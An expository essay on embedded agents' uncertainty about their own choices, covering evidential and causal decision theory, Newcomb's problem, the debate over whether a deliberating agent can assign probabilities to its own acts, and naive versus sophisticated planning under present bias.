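# Agents That Are Uncertain About Their Own Future Choices

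## How an agent can appear in its own model of the world

Decision theory is the study of how to choose among actions whose results are uncertain. In most textbook problems, the agent is uncertain about the outside world, such as the weather, the market or another player's hand. But an agent's own choices are also events in the world, so an agent that predicts the world in enough detail has to predict its own choices too. Philosophers and AI researchers have asked what such an agent should believe about its next choice while it is still deciding, and whether that belief interferes with the decision.

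An *agent* is anything that picks actions and receives observations, such as a person, a chess program or a robot. Its *policy* is the rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, after each possible history of actions and observations. Its *world model* is whatever it uses to predict what it will observe and what would follow from its actions. To rank actions, the agent also needs *utilities*, which are numbers for how much it values each outcome. An action's *expected utility* is the average of these numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent takes that action.

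In Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student wonders whether to study for an exam. If she studies, passing is worth 1 to her and failing −8. If she has fun instead, passing is worth 5 and failing −2. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. The only difficulty is how to interpret the word "if" in these statements.

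### Outside the world and inside it

An agent that stands outside its world can easily consider what would happen if it took a given action. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. The game is a function from button presses to pixels. Alexei may not know which game he is playing, but for any game he can work out what each press would do. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

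Emmy, the other character, lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She has only that environment, with no function to feed actions into, and her choice is "just another fact about the environment". Since she will take exactly one action, it isn't obvious what it means to say that she picked the best of several. An *embedded agent* is, like Emmy, part of the world it models, so its own choice is one of the facts in that world.

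Alexei's position is a good description of a program that plays chess or Go, as Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*. It doesn't fit a distant space probe that has to check and repair itself, or a program that meets other programs running the same code.

A complete model of Emmy's world would also be too large for her to hold. It would include a complete model of Emmy, which would include her model of the world, and so on, so any model she has of herself must leave something out. *Embedded World-Models*, a companion piece by Demski and Garrabrant from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes this as an agent being unable to fit inside its own head.

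Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, give the contrast a mathematical form. An ordinary Bayesian learner spreads its belief over possible *environments*, each of them a rule that turns a history and an action into probabilities for the next observation. Their embedded learner spreads its belief over possible *universes*. A universe is a probability distribution over the whole sequence of actions and observations, with the learner's own actions included. From this one mixture the learner gets two forecasts:

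- a self-model, P(next action | history)
- an environment model, P(next observation | history, action)

When the learner acts, it gives more weight to the universes in which that action was likely, and those universes may also differ from the others in what they predict about everything else. So the learner can learn about the world by observing its own actions. Everitt and colleagues give the example that looking at cat pictures online is a way to procrastinate, but may also be evidence that the air in the room is bad.

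### Conditioning and intervening

How one interprets the "if" in expected utility determines whether someone considering looking at cat pictures should count the bad air as a reason not to.

To *condition* on an action is to suppose one has learned that it happens and update every belief accordingly. This gives P(outcome | action), defined as P(outcome and action) / P(action). To *intervene* is to suppose that something sets the action from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes. Then only beliefs about the action's effects change, giving P(outcome | do(action)), in the notation of Judea Pearl's work on causality.

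Everitt and colleagues make the difference exact with a hidden state *s*, which the agent can't see and which may influence both its action *a* and the outcome *e*:

P(e | a) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s | a)

P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s)

Only the last factor differs, because conditioning treats the action as evidence about the hidden state, while intervening leaves beliefs about that state unchanged.

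Another of Schwarz's examples shows how much that matters. Suppose someone believes, as tobacco companies once suggested, that smoking doesn't cause cancer and that a gene causes both cancer and the wish to smoke. Smoking is worth +1 to her and cancer −10, and she puts the probability of cancer at 80% given that she smokes and 20% given that she doesn't. If she conditions, smoking scores 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and abstaining scores 0.2 × (−10) = −2, so she abstains. If she intervenes, the probability of cancer is some number *c* whatever she does, since smoking can't give her the gene. Smoking then scores 1 − 10*c* and abstaining scores −10*c*, so she smokes.

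The two main schools of decision theory correspond to these two calculations.

*Evidential decision theory* ranks actions by expected utility computed with P(outcome | action). An agent that follows it takes the action it would be happiest to learn it had taken.

*Causal decision theory* ranks actions by expected utility computed with P(outcome | do(action)). An agent that follows it takes the action with the best expected effects and ignores anything else the choice may be evidence of.

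Some philosophers doubt that this dispute is about rationality. Schwarz (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, discusses Meek and Glymour's suggestion that everyone could use conditional probabilities, and that the two camps differ only over whether to regard one's own act as an intervention. On that reading, they disagree about how an agent should model itself. The question is harder for embedded agents, because an intervention has to cut a particular variable off from its causes. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, note that an accurate description of a machine contains no single item "the machine's action", only a great many transistors from which the action arises.

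### Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma

Two thought experiments come up often in this literature. The physicist William Newcomb invented one of them in 1960, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophers.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A very reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. The agent knows all this.

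| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the agent believes the forecast is 95% likely to be right. Evidential decision theory conditions on each action, which gives an expected $950,000 for one-boxing and $51,000 for two-boxing, so it favors one-boxing. Causal decision theory treats the action as an intervention, which leaves the probability of the million unchanged. It favors two-boxing, which pays $1,000 more whether or not the million is there. Philosophers have not settled which choice is right in more than fifty years. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of respondents favored two-boxing and 21.3% favored one-boxing.

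The *twin prisoner's dilemma* needs no predictor. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without communicating. In Soares and Fallenstein's version they are identical deterministic programs, and both know it. The payoffs, with the row player's first, are these:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who intervenes gives the twin some fixed probability *p* of cooperating. Cooperation then scores 2*p* and defection 2*p* + 1, so the player defects. A player who conditions knows that the choices will match, so they compare 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperate.

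These are closer to being one problem than they look. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners Dilemma*, observed that the best way to predict whether someone will take the thousand is to make a replica of him, put it in a replica of his predicament, and watch. The twin is such a replica. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the essential feature is "an inferior act's correlation with a good state that it does not causally promote". (A one-boxer would dispute "inferior".)

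The twins' choices are logically linked. Both programs carry out the same computation, so they can't produce different outputs, even though neither affects the other. Each player can know this and also know the program line by line. What, then, could it still be uncertain about?

### Knowing the code and not the output

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes someone looking at a computer with an input wire and an output wire. She knows the program but may still be unsure of the output. She may not know the input, perhaps because it depends on a coin toss she didn't see. Or she may know everything about the setup but not have worked out the answer, for example if the program computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even or odd. The second kind of uncertainty is *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one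 already knows but has not yet computed. She could resolve it by thinking, without any new observation.

An agent that has read its own source code is in the same position. The code and the input determine the action, but the agent still has to find out which action that is, and the obvious way is to run the code, i.e. to deliberate.

An agent cannot, in general, use a shortcut to predict its own decision. *A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) shows this with an argument from the theory of computation. Suppose a method could correctly forecast, within a time limit T, the yes-or-no decision of every decider that finishes within T. Someone could then build a decider that runs the method on itself and does the opposite of the forecast. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so this decider also finishes within the limit. The method should therefore forecast its decision correctly, but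 the forecast is wrong by construction. Hence any fully general method must sometimes take longer than the decider itself.

Lloyd's argument only rules out a shortcut that works for every decision. Many particular decisions are still easy to foresee. For example, anyone can predict what a program that reads "always cooperate" will do, and so can the program itself. But the argument does show that an agent can be ignorant of its coming decision even if nothing in its decision process is random and it knows exactly how that process works.

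Standard probability theory does not allow this kind of ignorance. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because a true statement follows from anything. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a perfect Bayesian (a reasoner whose probabilities obey every law) must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The same applies to every logical truth, including truths such as "this program, on this input, outputs *cooperate*."

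Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, argues that this demand conflicts with ordinary judgments of rationality. A first-year logic student who starts a truth table for an unfamiliar formula isn't irrational for being unsure of the result. Pettigrew follows Ian Hacking in loosening the theory so that a reasoner may give some probability to any possibility her own thinking hasn't yet ruled out, including possibilities that a better logician would know to be contradictory.

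If an embedded agent is a perfect Bayesian and knows its own deterministic code and its input, it assigns probability 1 to the action it will take and 0 to every other action. For those other actions, P(outcome | action) is undefined, because computing it requires dividing zero by zero. The agent therefore can't use conditional probabilities to compare its choice with the alternatives.

One fix is to require the agent to have some doubt about what it will do. Everitt and colleagues stipulate that the agent's model must give every action positive probability. Meulemans and colleagues require a "grain of uncertainty", which can be met by including one universe in which everything happens at random. Either requirement avoids dividing by zero, but neither guarantees a sensible answer. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action and would take the best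 one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Conditional on taking the best action, its circuits are faulty and it would pay a lot for a reset, so the best action looks bad.

### Three questions and four treatments

That example turns on a distinction that is easy to lose. An agent can be uncertain about its own conduct in at least three ways:

- What will I choose now?
- What will I choose later?
- What would happen if I chose otherwise?

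An agent that predicts what it will choose now is predicting the very thing it is deciding, so the prediction and the decision can affect each other. Predicting what it will choose later is more like predicting the choice of another person, whom the present agent can influence but not simply command. Everitt and colleagues describe how this second kind of prediction can be wrong. An agent plans its next step, observes exactly what it planned for, and then does something else. This can happen to an agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead, because it has new considerations to take into account after every step, but it doesn't happen to an agent that plans for a fixed lifetime.

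An *action counterfactual* is a claim about what would happen if the agent took a given action, including one it will not take. The answer to "What would happen if I chose otherwise?" is an action counterfactual, not a forecast. Someone in Newcomb's problem may be certain that she will one-box and still wonder what she would have found by taking both boxes. She can't find out by predicting her own choice more accurately. If anything, that makes the question harder, because conditioning on an action with probability zero means dividing by zero.

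Researchers have treated an agent's unknown choice in four main ways. The first is to give it a probability, like any other event, though philosophers disagree about whether someone can do that while deliberating. The second is to treat it as an unproved fact, so that the agent looks for proofs about what its own code will do and what would follow. An agent built this way can reason its way to taking $5 when it could have had $10. The third is for a learning agent to discover its own policy from experience, by observing its past actions and updating on them. Self-AIXI, a self-predicting relative of Marcus Hutter's idealized learner AIXI, does this. The fourth is for the agent to keep a set of probability distributions over what it might do, without judging which is more likely, and prepare for whichever one an imagined adversary would pick.

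## Whether a deliberating agent can assign a probability to its own choice

Giving the choice a probability seems the easiest of the four treatments, since agents already do this for everything else they are unsure about. An *act credence* is the probability that a deliberating agent gives to performing one of its options. ("Credence" is the philosophers' word for a degree of belief.) Someone deciding between red and white wine might give a 70% probability to choosing red, and a friend could certainly assign a probability to that person's choice.

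Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that an agent can't assign probabilities to her own choices, at least while she is still deciding. Isaac Levi defended the same view for many years with the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Spohn thought that "probably anyone will find it absurd" to have probabilities for things one can do at will. Hájek (2016) quotes that sentence in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* and replies that he doesn't find it absurd.

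The thesis concerns only the chooser, and its defenders accept that the friend can forecast the order. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, distinguishes the thesis from the claim that even an observer with full information can't always predict a free agent's choice. That claim is closer to Lloyd's argument about a decider that does the opposite of whatever is forecast.

### Impossible, irrational or useless

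Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes the weak thesis that a deliberating agent gives none of her options a probability of 0 or 1 from the strong thesis that she gives them no probabilities at all. Many philosophers accept some form of the weak thesis, since someone who is already certain that she'll order red seems to have nothing left to decide. The dispute is mostly about the strong thesis, which can mean at least three things.

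A deliberating agent might be unable to have act credences, which are probabilities she assigns to her own current options. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, show that act credences are impossible in the model of belief that Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926. Ramsey defined the strength of a person's belief by the gambles she would choose, and a gamble on the choice she is currently making reveals nothing about what she expects to do.

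They might be possible but irrational, which is how Hájek states the thesis he attacks.

An agent's credences about its own choice might play no role in its deliberation. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, his reply to Rabinowicz, Levi (2007) says that an agent can have such credences without incoherence, but he calls them "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned".

None of these versions has to cover later choices. Ramsey allowed that someone can wonder whether she'll keep something up, as long as she treats her future self as a separate person. Levi lets an agent forecast her own later choices just as she would forecast someone else's. A forecast of a later choice is plainly useful now, so the objection that forecasts are useless applies only to the present choice. According to Rabinowicz, in 1978 Spohn considered extending the thesis to future actions, but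 by 1999 he allowed probabilities for them. Frederic Schick does extend the weak thesis to later choices, arguing that one can agonize today over tomorrow's options.

Rabinowicz uses a small game to show what goes wrong if an agent isn't allowed to assign probabilities to any of his own choices, including future ones. Player X can stop at once, and then both players get 9. If X continues, player Y can stop, and both get 0. If Y also continues, X moves once more, and both players get 0 if he stops and 10 if he continues. If X is sure that Y will continue, he should continue at the start only if his probability *p* of continuing at the end is above 90% (10*p* > 9). He can't make this comparison if he isn't allowed to assign a probability to his own last move.

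### The betting argument

Spohn's main argument relies on an old way of measuring belief, which is to find the odds at which someone will bet. Suppose she would as happily buy as sell, for 90, a ticket that pays 200 if it rains. Her *betting rate* for rain is then 90/200 = 0.45, and on this view that is her credence. As Rabinowicz reconstructs it, the argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who has a credence in something has a betting rate for it.
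2. A betting rate is a fixed ratio of price to payout, whatever the payout.
3. A bet on one's own present act is attractive if, and only if, the net gain (payout minus price) is big enough to lift that act above the alternatives.
4. The net gain can change while the ratio stays the same. So there is no betting rate for a present act, and therefore no act credence.

Suppose an agent is choosing between A, which is worth 10 to her, and B, which is worth 9. Someone offers her a ticket that pays 5 if she does B. If she buys it at price *p* and does B, she gets 9 + 5 − *p* = 14 − *p*. If she ignores the ticket and does A, she gets 10. So she should buy the ticket and do B at any price below 4, however unlikely she thought B was beforehand.

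If her top price measured her credence in B, that credence would be 4/5, or 0.8. But the same calculation gives 0.5 for a ticket that pays 2, which is worth buying only below 1, and 0.9 for a ticket that pays 10, which is worth buying below 9. In general, her top price is the payout minus the 1 she gives up by doing B instead of A, so it reflects the gap in value between her options rather than her credence in B.

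Rabinowicz objects to step 3. The agent could buy the ticket and then not do B, so if she doubts that she'd follow through, she may refuse a ticket that looks profitable. To have no doubts, she would need to be certain of her own rationality. But then, if she can work out which option is rational, she would also be certain what she'll do, which the weak thesis rules out. An argument for the strong thesis shouldn't depend on denying the weak one.

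Rabinowicz then repairs the argument. Suppose the agent thinks it likely, but not certain, that she would do B after buying the ticket. The offer itself then makes her think B more probable, so the price she accepts doesn't measure how probable she thought B was before the offer. But this reasoning would also rule out measuring her probabilities for future choices, because offering her a ticket on what she'll do next Tuesday also changes what she is likely to do then. Rabinowicz considers a fix in which she forgets the ticket as soon as she has bought it. The ticket then can't influence her on Tuesday, so its price can measure her expectation. She has no time to forget a ticket on a choice she is making right now, so the repaired argument applies only to present choices, which matches Levi's distinction between present and future choices.

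Rabinowicz concedes that if credences are betting rates, a deliberating agent has no act credences, but he denies that credences are betting rates. Hájek denies it too, and gives the example of falling asleep. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he held a ticket paying a million dollars for falling asleep, he would be much less confident, and he pictures himself pounding his pillow at 5 a.m. The bet changes the credence it is meant to measure, but he had a credence about falling asleep before anyone mentioned a bet. This seems enough to show that the betting argument doesn't prove that act credences can't exist.

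Rabinowicz describes a bet that would, in principle, measure an agent's credence that she will do B. She promises to trade a ticket at a set price, with no idea whether she'll have to buy it or sell it. Say her credence in B is 0.3 and the ticket pays 5 if she does B. At a price of 1.5, both sides have an expected value of zero. At any other price, one side has a negative expected value, so an agent who guards against the worse side accepts only at 1.5. Since she doesn't know which side she'll hold, the promise gives her no new motive for doing B or avoiding it. Rabinowicz admits that people are almost never this ignorant, and that she would refuse the bet under Levi's own rule for choosing under uncertainty.

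### Levi's argument and the empty principle

Levi's argument uses a bet on the better option. Suppose A is worth 10 to her and the ticket pays 5 if she does A. Buying it at price *p* and doing A gives her 15 − *p*. At a price of 5 she still gets 10, which is as much as A gives her without the ticket and more than B does. So she would pay the full 5, and her betting rate for A is 1. If her betting rate is her credence, she is certain that she'll do A.

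Levi holds that an option isn't available to an agent who is certain she won't take it. If she is certain she won't take B, A is the only option available to her, and the principle "choose the best available option" excludes nothing. The same would happen in every decision, so principles of rational choice would never rule anything out. Levi sees no contradiction in that, but he thinks it would make any serious theory of rational choice impossible, so he gives up act credences, the probabilities an agent assigns to her own choices.

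Rabinowicz replies that someone can be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them on its own. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be ready to swerve and accelerate, but he isn't ready to accelerate if he doubts that he'll swerve. Similarly, the agent may be ready to both buy the ticket and do A without being ready to buy the ticket on its own.

Levi answers that the agent doesn't buy the ticket separately from choosing between A and B. While she deliberates, she is choosing among four options (A or B, each with or without the ticket). For "buy the ticket and do A" to be an option, she must be certain that she will do both if she chooses it. She could consider the ticket on its own only if what she does weren't under her control, and then she wouldn't be deliberating.

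Levi has the stronger argument in this exchange, but it shows less than it seems to because, as he says himself, it assumes that credences and betting rates coincide. Someone who drops that assumption, as Rabinowicz and Hájek do, can still assign credences to their own choices and accept that those credences don't determine any betting rates.

Hájek's deeper objection is that an agent can be certain she'll choose rationally without yet knowing which option that will be. She may need time to work it out, and until then she can't rule out the inferior options. If she were so ideal that she saw the answer at once, she wouldn't deliberate, and Hájek suggests that the slogan should then be "rationality crowds out deliberation". In the example with A and B, the agent is given the values 10 and 9 from the start. An agent that has to compute those values, like a machine that knows its own code but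 hasn't finished running it, could be sure of picking the better option but only 60% sure that this is A.

### Whether act credences do any work

Spohn's second argument doesn't involve bets. A decision maker takes the act she likes most, however probable it is. In the example, 10 is more than 9 whether the probability of B is 0.01 or 0.99. If the probability never affects her choice, Spohn sees no sense in attributing it to her. He told Rabinowicz that the strong thesis is so intuitive for this reason.

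Rabinowicz asks why a deliberating agent should give up a harmless belief about what she will choose. At noon she may have had good evidence about what she'd order in the evening. She still has that evidence in the evening, and starting to deliberate doesn't refute it. A credence about her own choice can also save effort, because an option that looks both unattractive and unlikely may not deserve much thought. Spohn replied that this treats decision theory as a theory of how deliberation unfolds, which he regards as a different subject.

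Hájek argues that, on the strong thesis, an agent's credence about her own choice vanishes when she starts deliberating and returns when she stops. Neither change comes from conditioning on new evidence, as the standard Bayesian rule requires. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply with the example of Miss Marple. Before lunch she was 75% confident that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is still working out what it implies. Calling her 75% confident would now be misleading, but she has not yet settled on a new credence. Any reasoner who needs time to update will have gaps like this.

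The story shows that a temporary gap in an agent's probabilities is unobjectionable, but not that deliberation has to produce one. Marple could keep her old probability while regarding it as out of date, as Liu and Price grant.

Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, agrees with Spohn that act credences never justify an act. He also denies that causal decision theory forces anyone to predict her own acts. What requires such predictions, he argues, is agency itself. She can't see herself as free to do A unless she believes that deciding on A will bring A about:

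P(A | she decides on A) = 1

P(not A | she decides on not-A) = 1

On his account, she also can't reach a decision without forming beliefs about what she is deciding. As A comes to look better, she becomes more confident that she'll decide on A, and that confidence helps bring about the decision. These claims together imply that she has an act credence. If she is 60% confident that she'll decide on A, she must be 60% confident that she'll do A.

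So for Joyce, act credences help explain how an action comes about but do not help justify it. He calls them "a kind of epiphenomena in decision theory", which is nearly the phrase Levi used to dismiss them.

Hájek adds that credences mainly serve to record uncertainty, and that a deliberating agent is uncertain about what she will do. He also endorses a comparison with utilities. In Leonard Savage's standard theory, how much an agent likes an event outside her control plays no part in her choice, but it would be odd to infer that she has no preferences among such events. This seems right. Spohn's argument shows at most that one kind of calculation can leave out act credences.

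### The argument from freedom

Many people find the thesis compelling because they feel they can't treat a choice that is up to them as something to forecast, rather than because of arguments about bets. Hájek says that when he presses philosophers for the argument, they tend to make vague remarks about agency and free will, and sometimes mention Kant.

Two versions are more definite. Huw Price has argued that, from her point of view, the chooser has no evidence about what she'll choose. Jennie Louise sets out, without quite endorsing it, the idea that deliberation presupposes that one is an agent, while prediction presupposes that one is an object pushed around by outside causes. Hájek replies to both that the friend across the table can forecast the order without denying that the chooser is free, and that the chooser usually has more evidence than the friend, because she knows her own record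 and can also notice her first slight inclination toward the red.

In *Deliberation and prediction*, a reply to Hájek, Vavova thinks that he parodies the best argument for the thesis when he should have reconstructed it. She says that ordering wine is too easy a case to bring out the problem, so she borrows a harder one from Berislav Marušić. Someone who has kept about 30% of her past exercise resolutions is thinking of running a marathon, which would take months of training. Believing that she'll succeed would go against her evidence, but if she believes that she'll probably fail, it's hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to do it.

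In a second version of the case, the runner is sure to stick to her training, but entry depends on a lottery that she has a 30% chance of winning. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases. Vavova argues that the runner shouldn't treat them the same when she deliberates, because she controls whether she gives up training but not whether she wins the lottery. If she views her own perseverance as a lottery draw, she is mistaken about what she controls and may bring about the failure she predicts.

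Vavova concludes that deliberation *complicates* prediction. Act credences are possible and needn't be irrational, but they have a different role for the person deciding. A smoker who knows how often people fail to quit should use that knowledge to plan, perhaps by finding support or not starting in a stressful month. Unlike Levi's thesis, Vavova's applies to later conduct, since the hard part of a resolution is keeping it in the months that follow.

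Vavova only sketches what the runner's credence should be. The runner could accept 30% as the objective chance and still be more confident than that, or she could keep the 30% but hold it less firmly. The problem with being more confident is that the 30% comes from past resolutions, and keeping those was up to the runner too. Vavova's account of how to *use* the number is more convincing than her suggestions for changing it.

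### Looking through the question

Liu and Price think that much of the dispute is about words, and that the two camps agree on something more fundamental. They start from what the philosopher Richard Moran calls *transparency*. If someone asks me whether I believe it's raining, I look out of the window rather than examine my mind. I answer the question about my belief by answering a question about the weather. But if someone asks whether I believed *yesterday* that it would rain, I have to consult my memory, just as I'd look for evidence about anyone else's beliefs.

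The same thing happens with choices. In *Heart of DARCness*, the owner of a guesthouse asks a guest each morning whether he wants toast and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow. He answers the first question by deciding and the second by forecasting, so both make sense. After a week of wrong forecasts, she sarcastically asks whether he wants toast today and whether he *expects* to order toast today. While he is deciding, he can only answer the second question by considering whether to have toast, which is the first question again. Liu and Price think this is what the crowding-out thesis gets right.

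They then show how easily the answer changes with the definitions of words. Suppose the guest's phone has a record of all his breakfasts and, while he deliberates, calculates the probability that he will choose toast. If "the agent" means the guest and his phone together, then this agent has an act credence while it deliberates, and the thesis is false. If "the agent" means whoever is responsible for the decision, the phone isn't part of the agent, so its forecast isn't the agent's credence. The answer also depends on the meaning of "belief". Joyce counts a forming intention as a kind of belief, so he finds act credences in every deliberation, while Ramsey and Levi reserve "belief" for states that respond to evidence and so find none.

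According to Liu and Price, the two sides share a principle that Joyce defends in a later paper, *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007). The principle is that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions. In other words, an agent who is still deciding may set aside her evidence about what she is likely to do. For the same reason, "I'm likely to do A, so I should do A" is bad reasoning, whether or not we call the likelihood a credence.

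This diagnosis fits Joyce and Levi well but Hájek less well, because he thinks a deliberating agent can and should use ordinary evidence about herself, including her track record.

### Which theories need the number

Someone building an agent can check directly whether a given formula contains a probability for the agent's own act, and the answer doesn't depend on the choice of words.

Savage's theory doesn't give probabilities to the agent's own acts. It gives them only to states of the world, which it assumes are independent of what the agent does. Richard Jeffrey's original evidential theory does, because it gives a probability to every proposition, including those about acts. Spohn suggested a way to avoid needing act probabilities, and Rabinowicz and Levi both accept that it works. The agent can take P(outcome | act) as basic instead of defining it as a ratio with P(act) as the denominator.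 A designer could do this with a world model that takes the action as input and returns probabilities for outcomes.

An act credence can still get in unnoticed. Rabinowicz points out that conditional probabilities running in both directions can fix the unconditional ones. Suppose a designer describes the predictor in Newcomb's problem as 95% accurate in both senses: whichever choice the agent makes, there is a 95% chance that the predictor forecast it, and whichever forecast the predictor makes, there is a 95% chance that it is right. With *q* for the probability of one-boxing and *f* for the probability that the predictor forecast one-boxing, this means:

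*q* = 0.95*f* + 0.05(1 − *f*)

*f* = 0.95*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*)

The only solution is *q* = *f* = 0.5. The designer has told the agent that it is 50% likely to one-box.

Causal decision theory is a harder case. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives its formula as

U(A) = Σ_K P(K) · u(A, K)

where each K is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. There is no P(A) in the formula, which supports Joyce's claim that the theory doesn't force agents to predict their acts. But Hájek points out that when the agent thinks K is correlated with its act, it can't have a probability for K without having one for the act. In Newcomb's problem with a 95% accurate predictor, the probability that the million is there is 0.05 + 0.9*q*. An agent that is 68% confident of the million is therefore committed to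 *q* = 0.7.

In Newcomb's problem this doesn't affect the causal ranking, which puts two-boxing first whatever *q* is, but it does in other problems. In Death in Damascus, for example, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will go to and waits there. If the prediction is 90% reliable and the agent gives probability *q* to the first city, the probability that Death is there is 0.1 + 0.8*q*. The second city looks safer when *q* is above 0.5 and the first when it is below, so without *q* the agent has no ranking. Causal theorists call this feature decision dependence and still rely on it. Fusco (2023) uses it to defend causal decision theory against a formal objection by Adam Elga. Levi concludes instead that a problem that can't be stated without act credences isn't a proper decision problem.

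Arguments in game theory also differ on whether players assign probabilities to their own moves. In a correlated equilibrium, players choose their moves after seeing signals that may be related to one another. Robert Aumann's argument for this solution assumes that all players start with the same probabilities for everyone's moves, including their own. Other results assume common knowledge that everyone is rational, so each player would know that she won't make an irrational move. Rabinowicz, following Schick, thinks a weaker assumption is usually enough for one-shot games, namely that each player believes that the *others* are rational, that each of them believes the same of the players other than herself, and so on.

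| Theory | Does it need a probability for the agent's own present act? |
|---|---|
| Savage's expected utility theory | No |
| Jeffrey's original evidential theory | Yes |
| Evidential theory with basic conditional probabilities | No, unless other probabilities fix one |
| Causal decision theory | Only if the relevant states are correlated with the act |
| Aumann's argument for correlated equilibrium | Yes |
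| One-shot games with belief in the other players' rationality | Usually not |

Some designs, such as the embedded learner of Meulemans and colleagues, predict the agent's own actions along with everything else, so they always have a value for P(next action | history). The betting argument is no objection to that value, since the designer can read it from the model without offering the agent a bet. The designer does have to decide where the agent may use it. Using it to estimate what a predictor has done is consistent with what Joyce and Hájek say, but counting a high value as a reason for the action would be the fallacy that Joyce describes. A design that computes P(outcome | act) as a ratio also has to keep the probability of every option still under consideration above 0.

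## Planning when a later self may choose differently

Most philosophers who deny that an agent can predict the choice it is making now accept that it can predict its later choices. The agent may not like what it predicts, because it may want something different when the time comes to choose.

O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, give a familiar example. On February 1, almost anyone would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 than eight hours on April 15. When April 1 arrives, most people are inclined to put the work off, even though it will then take eight hours. O'Donoghue and Rabin call such preferences *present-biased* and describe them with a formula from earlier economists:

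U_t = u_t + β(δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + …)

Here u_t is how well things go for the person in period *t*. Ordinary impatience, δ, discounts each further period by the same factor. When β is below 1, it reduces the weight of all future periods relative to the present. With β = 1/2 and δ = 1, the two jobs count as 3.5 and 4 hours in February, so the person prefers the earlier one. On April 1 they count as 7 and 4, so the person now prefers the later one.

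A person may stop wanting to follow a plan even though the work hasn't changed and she has learned nothing new. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that if the weight she gives to a date depends on how far off it is, she can count on still wanting to follow her plan only if that weight falls by the same proportion with each additional year of delay. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same to her in 1956 as it is in 1957.

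### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, describes someone on a coffee break who can watch no television, one episode or two. Before she starts, she likes one episode best and two least, since two would leave her work undone. After the first episode she likes two best and none least. What she does depends on how she treats her later choice:

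- A *naive* chooser picks the plan that looks best now and assumes that she'll follow it. She plans to watch one episode and watches two.
- A *sophisticated* chooser forecasts what she'll do later and picks, in Strotz's words, "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". She expects that one episode would lead to two, so she watches none.
- A *resolute* chooser picks the plan that looks best now and carries it out, even if she would later prefer to depart from it. She watches one.

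Robert Strotz described naive and sophisticated choosers, Peter Hammond developed the comparison between them in the 1970s, and Edward McClennen later argued for resolute choice.

### Same preferences, different forecasts

O'Donoghue and Rabin show how much an agent's forecast of its own later choices can matter by itself. In their example, someone has to write a report for work on one of the next four Saturdays, and will miss that day's film. The films get better each week, and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to him. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever he writes it, so only the value of the missed film matters. An agent with constant preferences (β = 1) writes the report on the first Saturday and misses the film worth 3.

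Now let β be 1/2, so that any later cost counts half. A sophisticated agent works backward from the end:

1. In period four he has no choice and pays 13.
2. In period three, acting costs 8 and waiting costs 13/2 = 6.5, so he would wait.
3. In period two, acting costs 5. He knows that he'd wait in period three, so waiting means paying 13 in period four, which counts as 6.5. He acts.
4. In period one, acting costs 3. He knows that he'll act in period two, which counts as 5/2 = 2.5, so he waits.

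He therefore writes the report in period two. A naive agent has the same β but believes that from next week on he'll behave as if β were 1.

| Period | Cost of acting now | What the sophisticated agent expects waiting to cost | What the naive agent expects waiting to cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5: waits | 2.5: waits |
| 2 | 5 | 6.5: acts | 4: waits |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5: would wait | 6.5: waits |
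| 4 | 13 | no choice | no choice: acts |

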